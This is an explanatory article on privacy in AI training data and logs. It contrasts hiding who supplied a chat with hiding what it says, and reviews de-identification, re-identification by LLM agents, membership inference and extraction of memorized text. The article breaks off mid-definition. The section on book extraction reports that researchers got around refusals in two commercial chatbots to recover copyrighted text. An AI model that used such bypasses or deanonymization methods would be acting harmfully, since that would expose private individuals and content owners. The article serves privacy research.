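# Identity privacy and content confidentiality in AI training, unlearning and monitoring logs

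## What is the difference between hiding who supplied data and hiding what it says?

Companies that run AI chatbots keep copies of what people type and use them to train new models, check the quality of answers and look for misuse. Several remove the account name before contractors read the text, and present this as a privacy safeguard. Removing the name helps protect the identity of the person who typed, but contractors can still read the content, and some contributors care only about keeping that confidential.

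*Identity privacy* protects against others learning who supplied a record, whom it is about, or whether a given person's record was used. *Content confidentiality* protects what a record says from people who have no right to know it, whoever supplied the record. A *contributor* is the person or organisation whose record entered a training set or a log.

Suppose Dana Ruiz, an engineer at the paint manufacturer Halden Coatings, asks a chatbot for help with an unreleased primer. She mentions that it cures in 40 minutes at 80 °C with 3.2% of a certain additive. Twenty colleagues discuss the same recipe in their own chats, each in different words. Dana would rather nobody traced her chat to her, because Halden forbids pasting such information into outside software. Halden wants to keep the curing time, temperature and additive concentration from its competitors.

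### Four outcomes for one recipe

Identity and content can each stay hidden or come out, which gives four combinations.

| | Content hidden | Content exposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity hidden** | The provider publishes a count of chats about industrial chemistry. Nobody suffers. | A competitor's chemist asks the chatbot how to speed up a primer, and the answer contains Halden's three numbers. Halden loses its lead. Dana loses nothing. |
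| **Identity exposed** | A list of account names and login times leaks, without any chats. Halden learns that Dana used a forbidden tool and disciplines her. The recipe is safe. | Dana's chat turns up in a public web archive under her full name. Dana and Halden both suffer. |

The worst of these has precedents. According to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*, a researcher found more than 130,000 chatbot conversations on the Internet Archive, which were apparently there because users had switched on a sharing setting. A researcher's account in the AI Incident Database describes archived Claude chats that each listed their creator's full name. The researcher could also search the collection for particular companies to see whether employees had leaked anything.

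Deleting Dana's name from the archived chat would move the chat from the bottom right of the table to the top right, but Halden's loss would be the same. A competitor who wants to copy the primer needs the time, temperature and percentage, not the name of the engineer who typed them.

Some contributors want the same outcome that ruins Halden. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) discusses the Panama Papers, leaked legal and financial documents about shell companies. The reporters eventually published their findings, but their sources' names should stay secret more or less forever. A whistleblower still needs identity privacy after the story is published, but no longer needs content confidentiality. Calling data "private" is therefore unclear without saying for whom it is private.

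### From prompt to output

What happens to Dana's chat depends first on which type of account she used. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, may train on individual users' chats unless they opt out, but excludes business accounts by default, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If Dana used a personal account at work, the terms Halden negotiated for its business account don't apply to the chat.

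The provider then stores the prompt and the answer in a log, together with account data. Anyone who breaks into that log gets both the name and the recipe. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes several such failures. In January 2025, security researchers found a publicly accessible database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It contained over a million lines of logs, including chat history and secret keys. A month later, a breach at a smaller service, OmniGPT, compromised more than 34 million user messages.

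Human review shows the difference between the two aims most clearly. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) relays an investigation of an OpenAI programme, known internally as Project Lily, in which contractors read real chats and rate the answers. They don't see usernames, but they do see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes hints at past activities and at where the person lives. A filter removes personal information first, though OpenAI concedes that it can miss uncommon identifiers. A better filter could close these gaps in identity privacy. But even a filter that removed all personal information would leave Halden's recipe on the contractor's screen, because nobody can rate an answer about curing primer without reading about the primer.

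In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and accompanying guidance, Google says it disconnects chats from the user's account before service providers receive them, but it also asks users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. At this stage, mostly contracts and access controls protect the content of chats. OpenAI, for example, binds its service providers to confidentiality, admits only people with a need to know, and logs every access to user content. Two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that OpenAI misled people about how private their conversations are, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

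The chat may go into training, with or without review. A language model predicts the next word in a text using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training software feeds the model text, compares each prediction with the word that followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. Pre-training does this over an enormous body of text, and fine-tuning continues on a smaller, selected set, often going over the same examples several times. If Dana's chat is in either set, each pass over it makes the model a little more likely to predict "3.2%" after words like hers.

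A model can reproduce passages from its training data. Brown and colleagues describe an attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that recovered a person's full name, address and phone number. OpenAI removes duplicate content to reduce the risk of repeating training data, which would make little sense if repetition were impossible. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* compares a model to a teacher who has understood the material without memorising it, and states that models keep no copies of their training data. That is right in the sense that the weights don't contain chats stored as files.

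Halden's risk depends on the kind of training. Mireshghallah and Li think verbatim leakage from pre-training is overrated, especially for text that appears fewer than four times. They take fine-tuning more seriously because it makes more passes over less data and often uses text from users. They cite memorization rates rising from 0–5% to 60–75%. These rates depend heavily on the set-up, so they don't predict how likely Dana's chat is to be memorized, but they do suggest that fine-tuning is the stage Halden should worry about.

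The precautions taken before training mostly protect identity. OpenAI describes leaving out sources that aggregate personal data, filtering personal information and teaching models to avoid answering requests for private details about individuals. A curing temperature is not personal information, so none of those three steps would catch it. Anthropic's stated policy goes a little further. In *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company promises to detach chats from the user ID and to filter or obfuscate "sensitive data", which could include a recipe if the filter could recognise one.

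Finally, a stranger asks the finished model a question. The answer might contain Dana's name, the recipe, both, or neither, which is by far the most likely. An answer that includes the three numbers harms Halden even if no hacker accessed the log and no reviewer disclosed anything.

Suppose Dana regrets the chat and deletes it. OpenAI erases deleted chats within 30 days, unless it needs them for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not affect training runs under way or models already trained on it. If users allow training, Anthropic may also keep de-identified data for up to five years.

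Under these rules, de-identification cuts the link between the chat and Dana's account, which she would need to withdraw the chat. A de-identified copy is a modest worry for Dana, but for Halden it can be worse than a copy with her name on it, because it still contains the recipe and Dana can no longer have it removed.

### A secret with twenty-one holders

Deleting Dana's chat completely would still leave her colleagues' twenty chats. This kind of problem is central to Brown and colleagues' paper. They argue that a model that preserves privacy reveals a secret only in the right contexts and to the right people. To build one, a developer would have to know which contexts those are, which pieces of text are part of the secret, and who already knows it. All three are hard to determine in ordinary language.

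The paper's main illustration is a set of text messages in which Alice tells Bob that she is getting divorced. If all her messages are deleted, Bob's reply, a question about custody of the children, still reveals the divorce. Deleting the whole conversation doesn't help either, because Bob has told Charlie in another one. Alice took no part in that conversation, so a search for her data would miss it. The paper also gives a real example from the Enron emails, a public collection of a bankrupt company's correspondence. An employee sent a colleague his wife's social security number, putting her at risk even though she had contributed nothing to the data.

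Information can also be widely shared and still be secret. Hundreds of employees may know the number of a company credit card. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers for over a year before publication, and removing duplicates from their emails would have done little to protect the secret, because the messages discussed the same topic in different words. The same is true of Halden's recipe. One engineer writes "3.2%", another writes "a bit over three percent", and a third asks why the primer is still tacky after half an hour at 80 °C. A filter that looks for repeated strings finds nothing to remove, but a model trained on this text still gets twenty-one examples about the same recipe.

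Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that its writers meant for the public, and use private data only in models that serve the user who supplied it. This is much stricter than what the large providers do. The paper shows that removing names, or limiting the influence of any one user's data, cannot guarantee that a shared secret will not leak. It does not prove that every secret in a training set will leak, and Brown and colleagues accept that both measures reduce risk. Part of their argument relied on how poorly the models of 2022 handled context, and is now dated. The rest has held up better, because the fact that makes a message sensitive is often not in the text.

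Mireshghallah and Li widen the picture in another direction. They distinguish five routes by which a language model system can expose data:

- a model repeats its training data;
- a provider exposes whole chats, through a breach, a court order or terms that users never understood;
- an AI agent, meaning a model that acts through other software, passes on something from a chat or a document;
- a user has a model infer facts about a person, such as a location, from innocuous text or photographs;
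- a user has a model gather scattered public facts about one person.

The recipe could escape by any of the first three routes. The last two mainly threaten people. Mireshghallah and Li had a language model sort 1,322 papers on AI privacy from 2016 to 2025. Repetition of training data accounted for 48.4% of the papers, exposure through the provider for 43.6%, and everything else for 8%. These percentages don't measure how much harm each route does. The taxonomy lists only users and bystanders as victims, so Halden, whose secret an employee typed in, would have to count as a bystander, though Mireshghallah and Li do mention that Samsung employees leaked proprietary data through ChatGPT.

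### Privacy as appropriate flow

Brown and colleagues take their standard from contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, treats privacy as a requirement that information be gathered and spread in ways that suit the setting and follow its norms, rather than as secrecy. The theory describes any flow of information by five things: the sender, the subject, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, called the transmission principle. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, give the example of a patient who shares their own medical data with a doctor for a check-up. Sharing the same data with the patient's employer instead would break the norm.

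Dana's chat fits the scheme fairly well. She is the sender, the provider is the recipient, the information is an unreleased formula, and her employment contract and the provider's terms set the conditions. Removing her name hides the sender, but if the formula then reaches a competitor, it has still gone to the wrong recipient. Under the theory, this can count as a breach of content confidentiality, which a search for names would miss. Brown and colleagues include non-disclosure agreements among the places where such norms are written down, and Nissenbaum (2007) points to the confidentiality rules of law and medicine.

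The theory fits less well in two places. First, it requires information to have a subject, and a curing schedule is about paint. Halden could be named as the subject, but Nissenbaum's 2004 article defended people against public surveillance, and a firm's interest in its lead over competitors is a different kind of claim. Second, the theory allows a breach of existing norms to be justified, depending on who gains, who loses and what the setting is for. If the primer gave off a dangerous vapour, disclosure might well be justified under that test, whereas content confidentiality, as defined above, depends only on whether the reader was entitled to the recipe.

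Researchers who use the theory often narrow it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine works on language models and found only one that kept to the theory's first principle, that privacy means appropriate flow. The others measured something narrower, such as leaks of "sensitive" data or breaches of a statute. One used leaked names and locations as a proxy for inappropriate sharing. By that measure, a message containing Halden's full recipe but no names or locations would count as harmless.

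Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, more so than email or social media posts. Nearly half had nonetheless discussed health topics with a chatbot. The survey covers only users, though, and in Dana's case the party with the most to lose did not use the chatbot.

### When the secret is also the clue

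With health data, a failure of identity privacy can also be a failure of content confidentiality. If a hospital trains a model only on the notes of patients with diabetes, anyone who establishes that Dana's notes were in the training set learns her diagnosis without seeing any text from them. Brown and colleagues single out clinical models for this reason.

Content can also reveal who supplied it. A rare disease, a profession and a small town may together be enough for re-identification, which means working out whom a nameless record belongs to. A recipe can identify a company in the same way. A chemist who knows that only one manufacturer buys a certain additive will guess that the nameless chat came from Halden. In such cases, hiding the contributor requires removing part of the content as well, and an editor who does so for Dana's sake may protect some of Halden's secret by accident. But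 the editor will stop once the text no longer identifies anyone. If the additive is common, "40 minutes at 80 °C" stays in because it identifies nobody.

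## What does removing names from text protect?

De-identification means removing or replacing names, account numbers and other identifiers while keeping the rest of the text. Software usually does this by first finding the passages that identify someone and then changing them.

The simplest detectors follow rules, such as search patterns that can catch most email addresses and phone numbers because these have predictable formats. Names have no predictable format, so many tools add a model trained on texts with the identifiers already marked. One such detector is Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), it estimates the probability of eight categories for each word or piece of a word: private persons, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and "secrets". A further step joins neighbouring labels,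 so that the software masks all of "Dana Ruiz" and not just "Dana".

The software can then mask, replace or generalise each passage. Masking puts a label such as [PERSON] in its place. Replacement puts in an invented value, which keeps the text readable. *SurrogateShield* (2026), for instance, describes a tool that takes its invented values from a library of fake data. Generalisation uses a broader category, such as a birth year instead of a birth date.

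A replacement can also be a code. If "Dana Ruiz" always becomes "User 4471" and the provider keeps a list of codes and names, the text is *pseudonymised*, and anyone with the list can restore the names. *Anonymous* text is supposed to resist re-identification by everyone, including people who compare it with other sources. Destroying the list does not make pseudonymised text anonymous. *The Curse of Dimensionality*, an article from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes how the internet company AOL released search queries grouped by user in 2006. Outsiders identified some of the users from names and places in the queries.

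Here is what each treatment does to a message like Dana's.

| Treatment | Text afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | Dana Ruiz, Halden Coatings. Our new primer cures in 40 minutes at 80 °C with 3.2% of the additive. Can we get it under 30? |
| Masking | [PERSON], [COMPANY]. Our new primer cures in 40 minutes at 80 °C with 3.2% of the additive. Can we get it under 30? |
| Pseudonymising | User 4471, Company 12. Our new primer cures in 40 minutes at 80 °C with 3.2% of the additive. Can we get it under 30? |
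| Generalising | An engineer at a paint manufacturer. Our new primer cures in 40 minutes at 80 °C with 3.2% of the additive. Can we get it under 30? |

The recipe stays in the text every time, even though all the tools worked as intended. Privacy Filter's "secret" category covers passwords, access keys and other credentials, not trade secrets. It has no category for companies either, so it would probably remove Dana's name and leave "Halden Coatings" beside the recipe. In the example that OpenAI published with the filter, it removes the names, address and phone number from a business email but leaves the discussion of the "Q2 rollout". It also removes the product launch date, but only because it labelled it a private date, so business content can't be reliably protected this way.

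Halden could train its own detector. OpenAI raised Privacy Filter's score on a set of legal and medical questions from 54% to 96% by training it further on a tenth of that set's training examples. A company that knows its recipes could label them in the same way and filter messages before sending them. A chatbot provider would find this harder because it doesn't know which of the millions of numbers in its users' chats are secret.

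### When the content identifies the person

Masking Dana's message will often hide who she is, but the remaining details can still identify a person, like the rare disease in a small town. Several recent experiments have measured this risk.

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who holds a de-identified dataset and knows three facts about someone in it. They split each original record into single claims, picked three at random and reworded them, because an acquaintance would rarely know the exact wording. A search model looked for the de-identified record that best matched these claims. A language model then compared that record with the original, claim by claim, to measure how much the attacker had learned.

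The test used patient descriptions from medical exam questions and chats from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. After a commercial Microsoft Azure tool had removed the identifiers, the attacker still found the right patient record 79% of the time and the right chat 82% of the time, compared with 92% and 97% for the original text.

Xin and colleagues' best-known result is that 74% of the information in the medical records could still be inferred after the Azure tool had run. This is a share of the information, not of patients, and no real patient was at risk. The figure was 85% for untouched records, and 20% could be inferred from the three facts alone. They call the overall measure a privacy score, but it combines identity privacy and content confidentiality. The linking rate is about identity, while the 74% is mostly about content. The 74% is high because the tool removes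 names, addresses and dates, which make up little of a medical history.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, studied 222,949 clinical notes on 170,283 real patients at a New York hospital. They removed identifiers with a standard medical tool and trained a small language model to predict six facts from the remaining text, including the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance. The model predicted sex with over 99.7% accuracy. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 82.78 for borough on the original notes and 78.35 on the de-identified ones, so removing the identifiers made little difference.

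In another test, with only the diagnosis left in, the score was 58.57. That is a weak signal, and a New York borough is much less specific than a name. But it shows that the medical facts themselves link content to identity, and removing them would make a medical note useless.

Jiang and colleagues then used the predictions to look for each patient in a database. In the best case for the attacker, the chance of picking the right person was 0.34%, about 37 times the best rate from guessing the most common answers. They call this estimate conservative because a real attacker might have other information about the patient. But they also assumed the attacker has a database of all the patients, which makes the attack easier. At that rate, an attacker would correctly identify roughly 170 people in a public collection of hospital records with about 50,000 patients.

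Attackers who can search the web do far better, at least against people who have left traces online. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts and gave the summaries to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users, a recall of 67%. Its precision, the share of its guesses that were right, was 90%. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

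In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They reached 45.1% recall at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% recall for an older method without language models. People who have written more are much easier to match. When the researchers tried to match Reddit users by the films they discussed, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

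Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for the average user, because people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. They also tested the agent on Anthropic's partly redacted interviews with scientists about their use of AI, whose subjects had been promised some protection. The team judged that the agent correctly named nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about past research, but it had no list of true names to check against.

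In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people. The best systems named the person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Without web search, three models that anyone can download still named 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training. Wen and Li then took 143 interviews that at least one model had solved and masked the names and other entities, which changed only 0.42% of the characters. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one model could still name the person in 85.3% of these interviews. The models identified people from ordinary phrasing, such as a role described together with a project and a time span.

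### The cost of heavier rewriting

If ordinary phrasing identifies people, hiding them requires changing that phrasing, which also changes what made the text useful. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured this on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews, all of which an earlier attack had linked to someone. Three AI models with web search tried to identify the interviewee from each rewritten version. To measure usefulness, Li and colleagues counted how many pairs of facts survived, each pairing a detail of the interviewee's background with something the interviewee reported.

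| Method | Interviewees still identified, out of 53 | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and other entities | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a language model, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, Li and colleagues' own method | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word changes with a strict mathematical guarantee | 0 | 0.0% |

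AURA does better than the older rewriting method on both privacy and usefulness, so better methods can improve both. It uses a web-searching model to list the details that could identify the interviewee, masks them, writes several versions of the missing passages and keeps the one that reveals least. Still, no method in the table both hides everyone and keeps the text useful. Xin and colleagues found the same trade-off with artificial medical records generated under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on the influence of any one record. The attacker learned little, but a model answered exam questions slightly worse with these records than with no patient description.

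Another option is to replace identifying facts with plausible false ones. When Wen and Li did this, the models' average accuracy at identifying people fell to 34.2%, but several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. Researchers who later use the text also have to work with the false facts.

For Halden, the usefulness column measures exposure. AURA kept between 96.4% and 97.8% of the facts about what interviewees reported, not counting their backgrounds. That is good for a sociologist and for the interviewees, but a company whose secret is among those facts would want the percentage close to zero. An unreleased recipe also isn't on the web, so a web search for identifying details would probably not flag it. Even the best current protection for Dana could therefore leave the three numbers in the text.

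### What a 99% score leaves out

Developers usually judge a de-identification tool by its recall, which here means the share of labelled identifiers that it found:

recall = identifiers found ÷ (identifiers found + identifiers missed)

Suppose the 21 Halden chats contain 100 labelled identifiers, and a tool masks 99 of them, missing only Dana's surname in a signature. Two colleagues never give their names, but one mentions being the only apprentice in the primer team and the other describes a patent that lists a single inventor.

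| | In the chats | Hidden by the tool | Still exposed | Counted in the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled identifiers | 100 | 99 | 1 | Yes |
| Chats in which other details identify the writer | 2 | 0 | 2 | No |
| Chats that reveal part of the recipe | 21 | 0 | 21 | No |

The tool scores 99%, but three engineers are still identifiable and all 21 chats still reveal the recipe. Catching the last surname would raise the score to 100% and help Dana, but it would not help the other two engineers or Halden.

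High recall doesn't show that a text is free of personal information, because recall is calculated only over the passages that annotators chose to label. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026), which presents a tool for customer-service conversations, nevertheless interprets high recall as a sign that text is "effectively free of personal information". *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested that interpretation on 675 court judgments and online texts. In some cases a tool had masked over 90% of the labelled passages, but only 33% of the personal information was safe from a language model that guessed from context. Tools that concentrated on one main person also left others in the text more exposed, which is a risk for people like the wife in the Enron emails, whose details someone else had typed.

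Recall also gives all identifiers equal weight. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAT-Bench* that a tool can score well by removing many mentions of gender while missing a date of birth, which does far more to narrow down who the person could be. They tested 12 tools on artificial texts based on US census data. A person counted as re-identified if an attacker recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or a combination of traits that fewer than five people share. The risk was 44% when the identifiers appeared in their usual form and 69% when they appeared in an unusual one. The tools lowered the risk on average, but none eliminated it.

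Even as a measure of detection, recall depends on the test. OpenAI reports 98% recall for Privacy Filter on a standard benchmark. On simple English sentences, it found 86% of identifiers when a clue such as "my home landline number" came before them, and 58% when the clue was missing. People often leave out such clues in a chat.

### The case for removing names anyway

Defenders of de-identification can accept all of these results and still recommend it. FPF's article, whose writer became AOL's first chief privacy officer after the search-query disaster, describes de-identification as managing risk rather than eliminating it. In the writer's experience, it can work for data that is well structured or closely held, if legal and technical controls support it. Strong guarantees are "far less feasible" for complex data that many parties receive.

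Most people who see a chat aren't trying to identify who wrote it. A contractor who rates hundreds of answers a day won't recognise a neighbour if the neighbour's name is missing. A thief who steals a log can't search it for a particular person by name, and using an agent to try to identify a million users would cost between one and four million dollars at Lermen and colleagues' prices. That would deter a casual thief, but not someone interested in a single profile.

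De-identification also protects some content, such as passwords and card numbers. These can do harm if stolen, no matter whose they are, and they have a form that software can learn to recognise. In a test on computer code, Privacy Filter found 96.5% of the text that made up real credentials. Halden's "40 minutes at 80 °C" is harder to recognise as confidential because it looks like any other cooking or curing instruction.

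Removing names protects people less over time, because the text stays the same while attackers get better models. In Wen and Li's test on masked interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, named 26.6% of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, named 79.0%. Part of the gap may come from GPT-4.1 Mini being a small model, but an attacker can always choose the stronger one. If a provider keeps de-identified chats for five years, as Anthropic may, the masking has to withstand every model released in that time.

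## What do memorization tests measure?

Masking changes the text that goes into training. How much of that text a model retains is a separate matter. Researchers use *memorization* to mean a model's retention of particular training text, as opposed to general patterns. Three kinds of test are common, and papers often discuss them all under that one name, although they measure different things.

| Test | Question | Whom a positive result concerns |
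|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Was this record in the training data? | Mostly the contributor, because the tester already has the text |
| Extraction | Can someone get this text out of the model? | Mostly the owner of the content, plus anyone the text names |
| Counterfactual memorization | Would the model behave differently without this record? | Both, in part, because it measures how much one contributor's record improves the model's predictions of a text |

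### Did the provider train on Dana's chat?

*Membership inference* means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Suppose Halden finds a draft of Dana's chat on her work laptop and wants to know whether she sent it. If the provider's model gives the draft an unusually high probability, that is evidence that she sent it, even though Halden learns nothing new about its own primer.

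Models also give a high probability to ordinary text that they never trained on, so it is hard to decide how high a probability suggests that a record was in the training data. The strongest attacks deal with this by training many comparison models, some with the record and some without it, and checking which group the target model resembles.

This takes so much computing power that, for years, researchers ran it only on small models and datasets. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 comparison models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters (weights). They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

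When the models were trained on their data once, as is common in pre-training, AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. For a model with 140 million parameters, ten passes over the same data raised AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. Dana, like Halden, is therefore probably at greater risk from fine-tuning than from pre-training.

A model's limited storage may partly explain why the signal is weak. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits of information per parameter about their particular training set. Hayes and colleagues' standard recipe used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. If a model spread its storage evenly, it would have only 3.6 ÷ 20 = 0.18 bits for each token. But storage is far from even, as the experiments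 with books below show.

Some earlier papers reported an AUC of about 0.8 on large models. Hayes and colleagues point out that these papers compared text from before a model's training cutoff with text from after it. An attack could score well on that test by recognising newer text, without detecting membership.

Even a real signal can be poor evidence against one person. Hayes and colleagues tested their attack on a pool of records, half of which were training data. Of the 1,000 records it flagged most strongly in one model, 713 had been in the training data. If only one in a hundred suspected chats had been used in training, the same error rates would mean that only about 2% of the flagged chats had been used.

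### Can a stranger get the recipe?

A competitor who doesn't have Dana's chat but wants to know what is in it could try *extraction*, which means getting a model to output text that it memorized. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, proposed *exposure* as an early measure of this risk. They put a random secret (a canary) into the training data. After training, they ranked every possible secret of the same format by the probability the model assigned it.

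exposure = log₂(number of candidate secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

One canary was the sentence "The random number is 281265017". There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the true number ranks first, the second term is zero and the exposure is about 30 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 20 bits, and halfway down the list it is 1 bit. In the experiment, the true number ranked first, and the model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit.

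Ordinary users may not come across a secret even if its exposure is high. After the words "The random number is", the model's most likely next digit was 0, although the canary began with 2. To find the number, someone would have to search for it deliberately or already know its first few digits.

The measure fits Halden's recipe less well. If a competitor considers 24 curing times, 30 temperatures and 100 additive concentrations, there are 72,000 candidates, so the maximum exposure is only about 16 bits. Carlini and colleagues defend this limit on the grounds that a secret with few alternatives is easy to guess anyway. That is true of a PIN, which a computer can try in an instant, but a chemist has to mix and cure a batch of primer to test each guess.

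Memorization is also harder to test with real secrets than with random numbers. A high rank for a random number is good evidence of memorization, because only training could make a model rank one random number above another. But a model might rank a real secret such as Halden's recipe highly because the recipe is sensible chemistry.

Google used the method on Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the messages of millions of users. A canary that appeared 10,000 times among about a billion sequences reached an exposure of 10, meaning the model assigned it about a thousand times the probability of a random phrase of the same kind. That was still far too low for Carlini and colleagues to extract it. In a much smaller translation model, four copies were enough for full memorization.

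### Size, repetition and prompt length

Most later work tests extraction directly. The tester gives the model the first part of a passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) used this test on the GPT-Neo models, whose training data is public. It counted a passage as extractable if the model's most likely continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly.

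They reported three effects:

- A model ten times as large could reproduce 19 percentage points more of the test passages.
- Passages that occurred more often in the training data were more likely to come out, though some came out after only a few repetitions.
- With 50 tokens of the original as a prompt, the largest model completed 33% of the passages. With 450 tokens it completed 65%.

The sample deliberately contained a much higher proportion of duplicated passages than the training data, so these percentages describe trends, not the share of all training text that a model will reproduce. As a check, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on other data. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the difference therefore came from memorization rather than from easily predicted passages.

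A study of existing training data can't fully separate the effect of repetition from other causes, because text that people copy often may also be simpler. To avoid this problem, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted book passages, biographies and other texts into the training data, each a randomly chosen number of times between zero and 256. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

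For a given number of copies, the models memorized less when the rest of the training data was larger. This gives Halden another reason to worry about fine-tuning, where its twenty-one chats would be part of a much smaller dataset. Models could also forget text that appeared only early in training.

### From average passages to whole books

Average extraction rates are usually low, and AI companies have cited them in copyright cases to argue that memorization is a rare fault. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) looked for variation that the averages hide by testing 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download.

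One memorization test calculates the probability that a model will produce the exact continuation of a passage, rather than only checking whether the most likely continuation is correct. It multiplies the probabilities of the continuation's tokens, so the result shrinks quickly with length. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole continuation is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The continuation counts as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which means the model would produce it at least once in a thousand attempts on average.

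Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from a large collection of pirated books, but almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. About 43% of the Harry Potter text was in passages that the model would complete correctly at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta, the figure was 0.12%. Halden would therefore learn almost nothing about its own recipe from an average of 0.6%.

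Cooper and colleagues also ran the test on books published after the Llama models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to the threshold, so the successes on older books were probably not due to chance.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards that these downloadable models lack. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial chatbots in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening from a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Two models refused at first, so the team used a known technique for getting around refusals. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

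| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter novel recovered | Did the team have to get around a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

These are the best single runs, and the settings differed between models, so they can't be used to rank the models by risk. The team had picked mostly books that Llama was known to have memorized, yet most runs recovered 10% of a book or less. The experiment does show that a whole book can be extracted from a commercial product despite its safeguards. Recovering the Harry Potter text from Gemini cost about $2.44.

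In all of these tests, the person asking already had some of the original wording. Halden's competitor could only describe the kind of primer they wanted, so a result by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, is more relevant. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The whole study covered 81 books by 47 authors.

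Fine-tuning only on novels by Haruki Murakami made the models reproduce text by more than thirty other authors. Some unbroken passages were over 460 words long. The models must have retained this text from earlier training, since neither the fine-tuning data nor the prompts contained it. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had about the same effect. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories produced almost no long passages, so learning the task was not enough by itself to cause the effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on text that resembles the original training data reactivates what a model has stored.

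Their headline measure needs careful interpretation because it counts matches as short as five words and pools 100 answers per summary. By this measure, the models fine-tuned on Murakami reproduced an average of 48.5% of the words in the other authors' books. Matches of five to nine words made up about three quarters of the total. The long passages are stronger evidence. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in stretches of more than 50 words.

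How far this applies to Halden is uncertain. Famous novels exist online in many copies and excerpts, and the study recovered more of the text of books with more Goodreads ratings. Nobody has quoted Halden's recipe on the web. Still, the study shows that a person can obtain a memorized text by describing its content, without knowing how it begins.

### What would change without one chat?

*Counterfactual memorization* measures how much better a model predicts a record because that record was in its training data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a record x as a difference between two averages:

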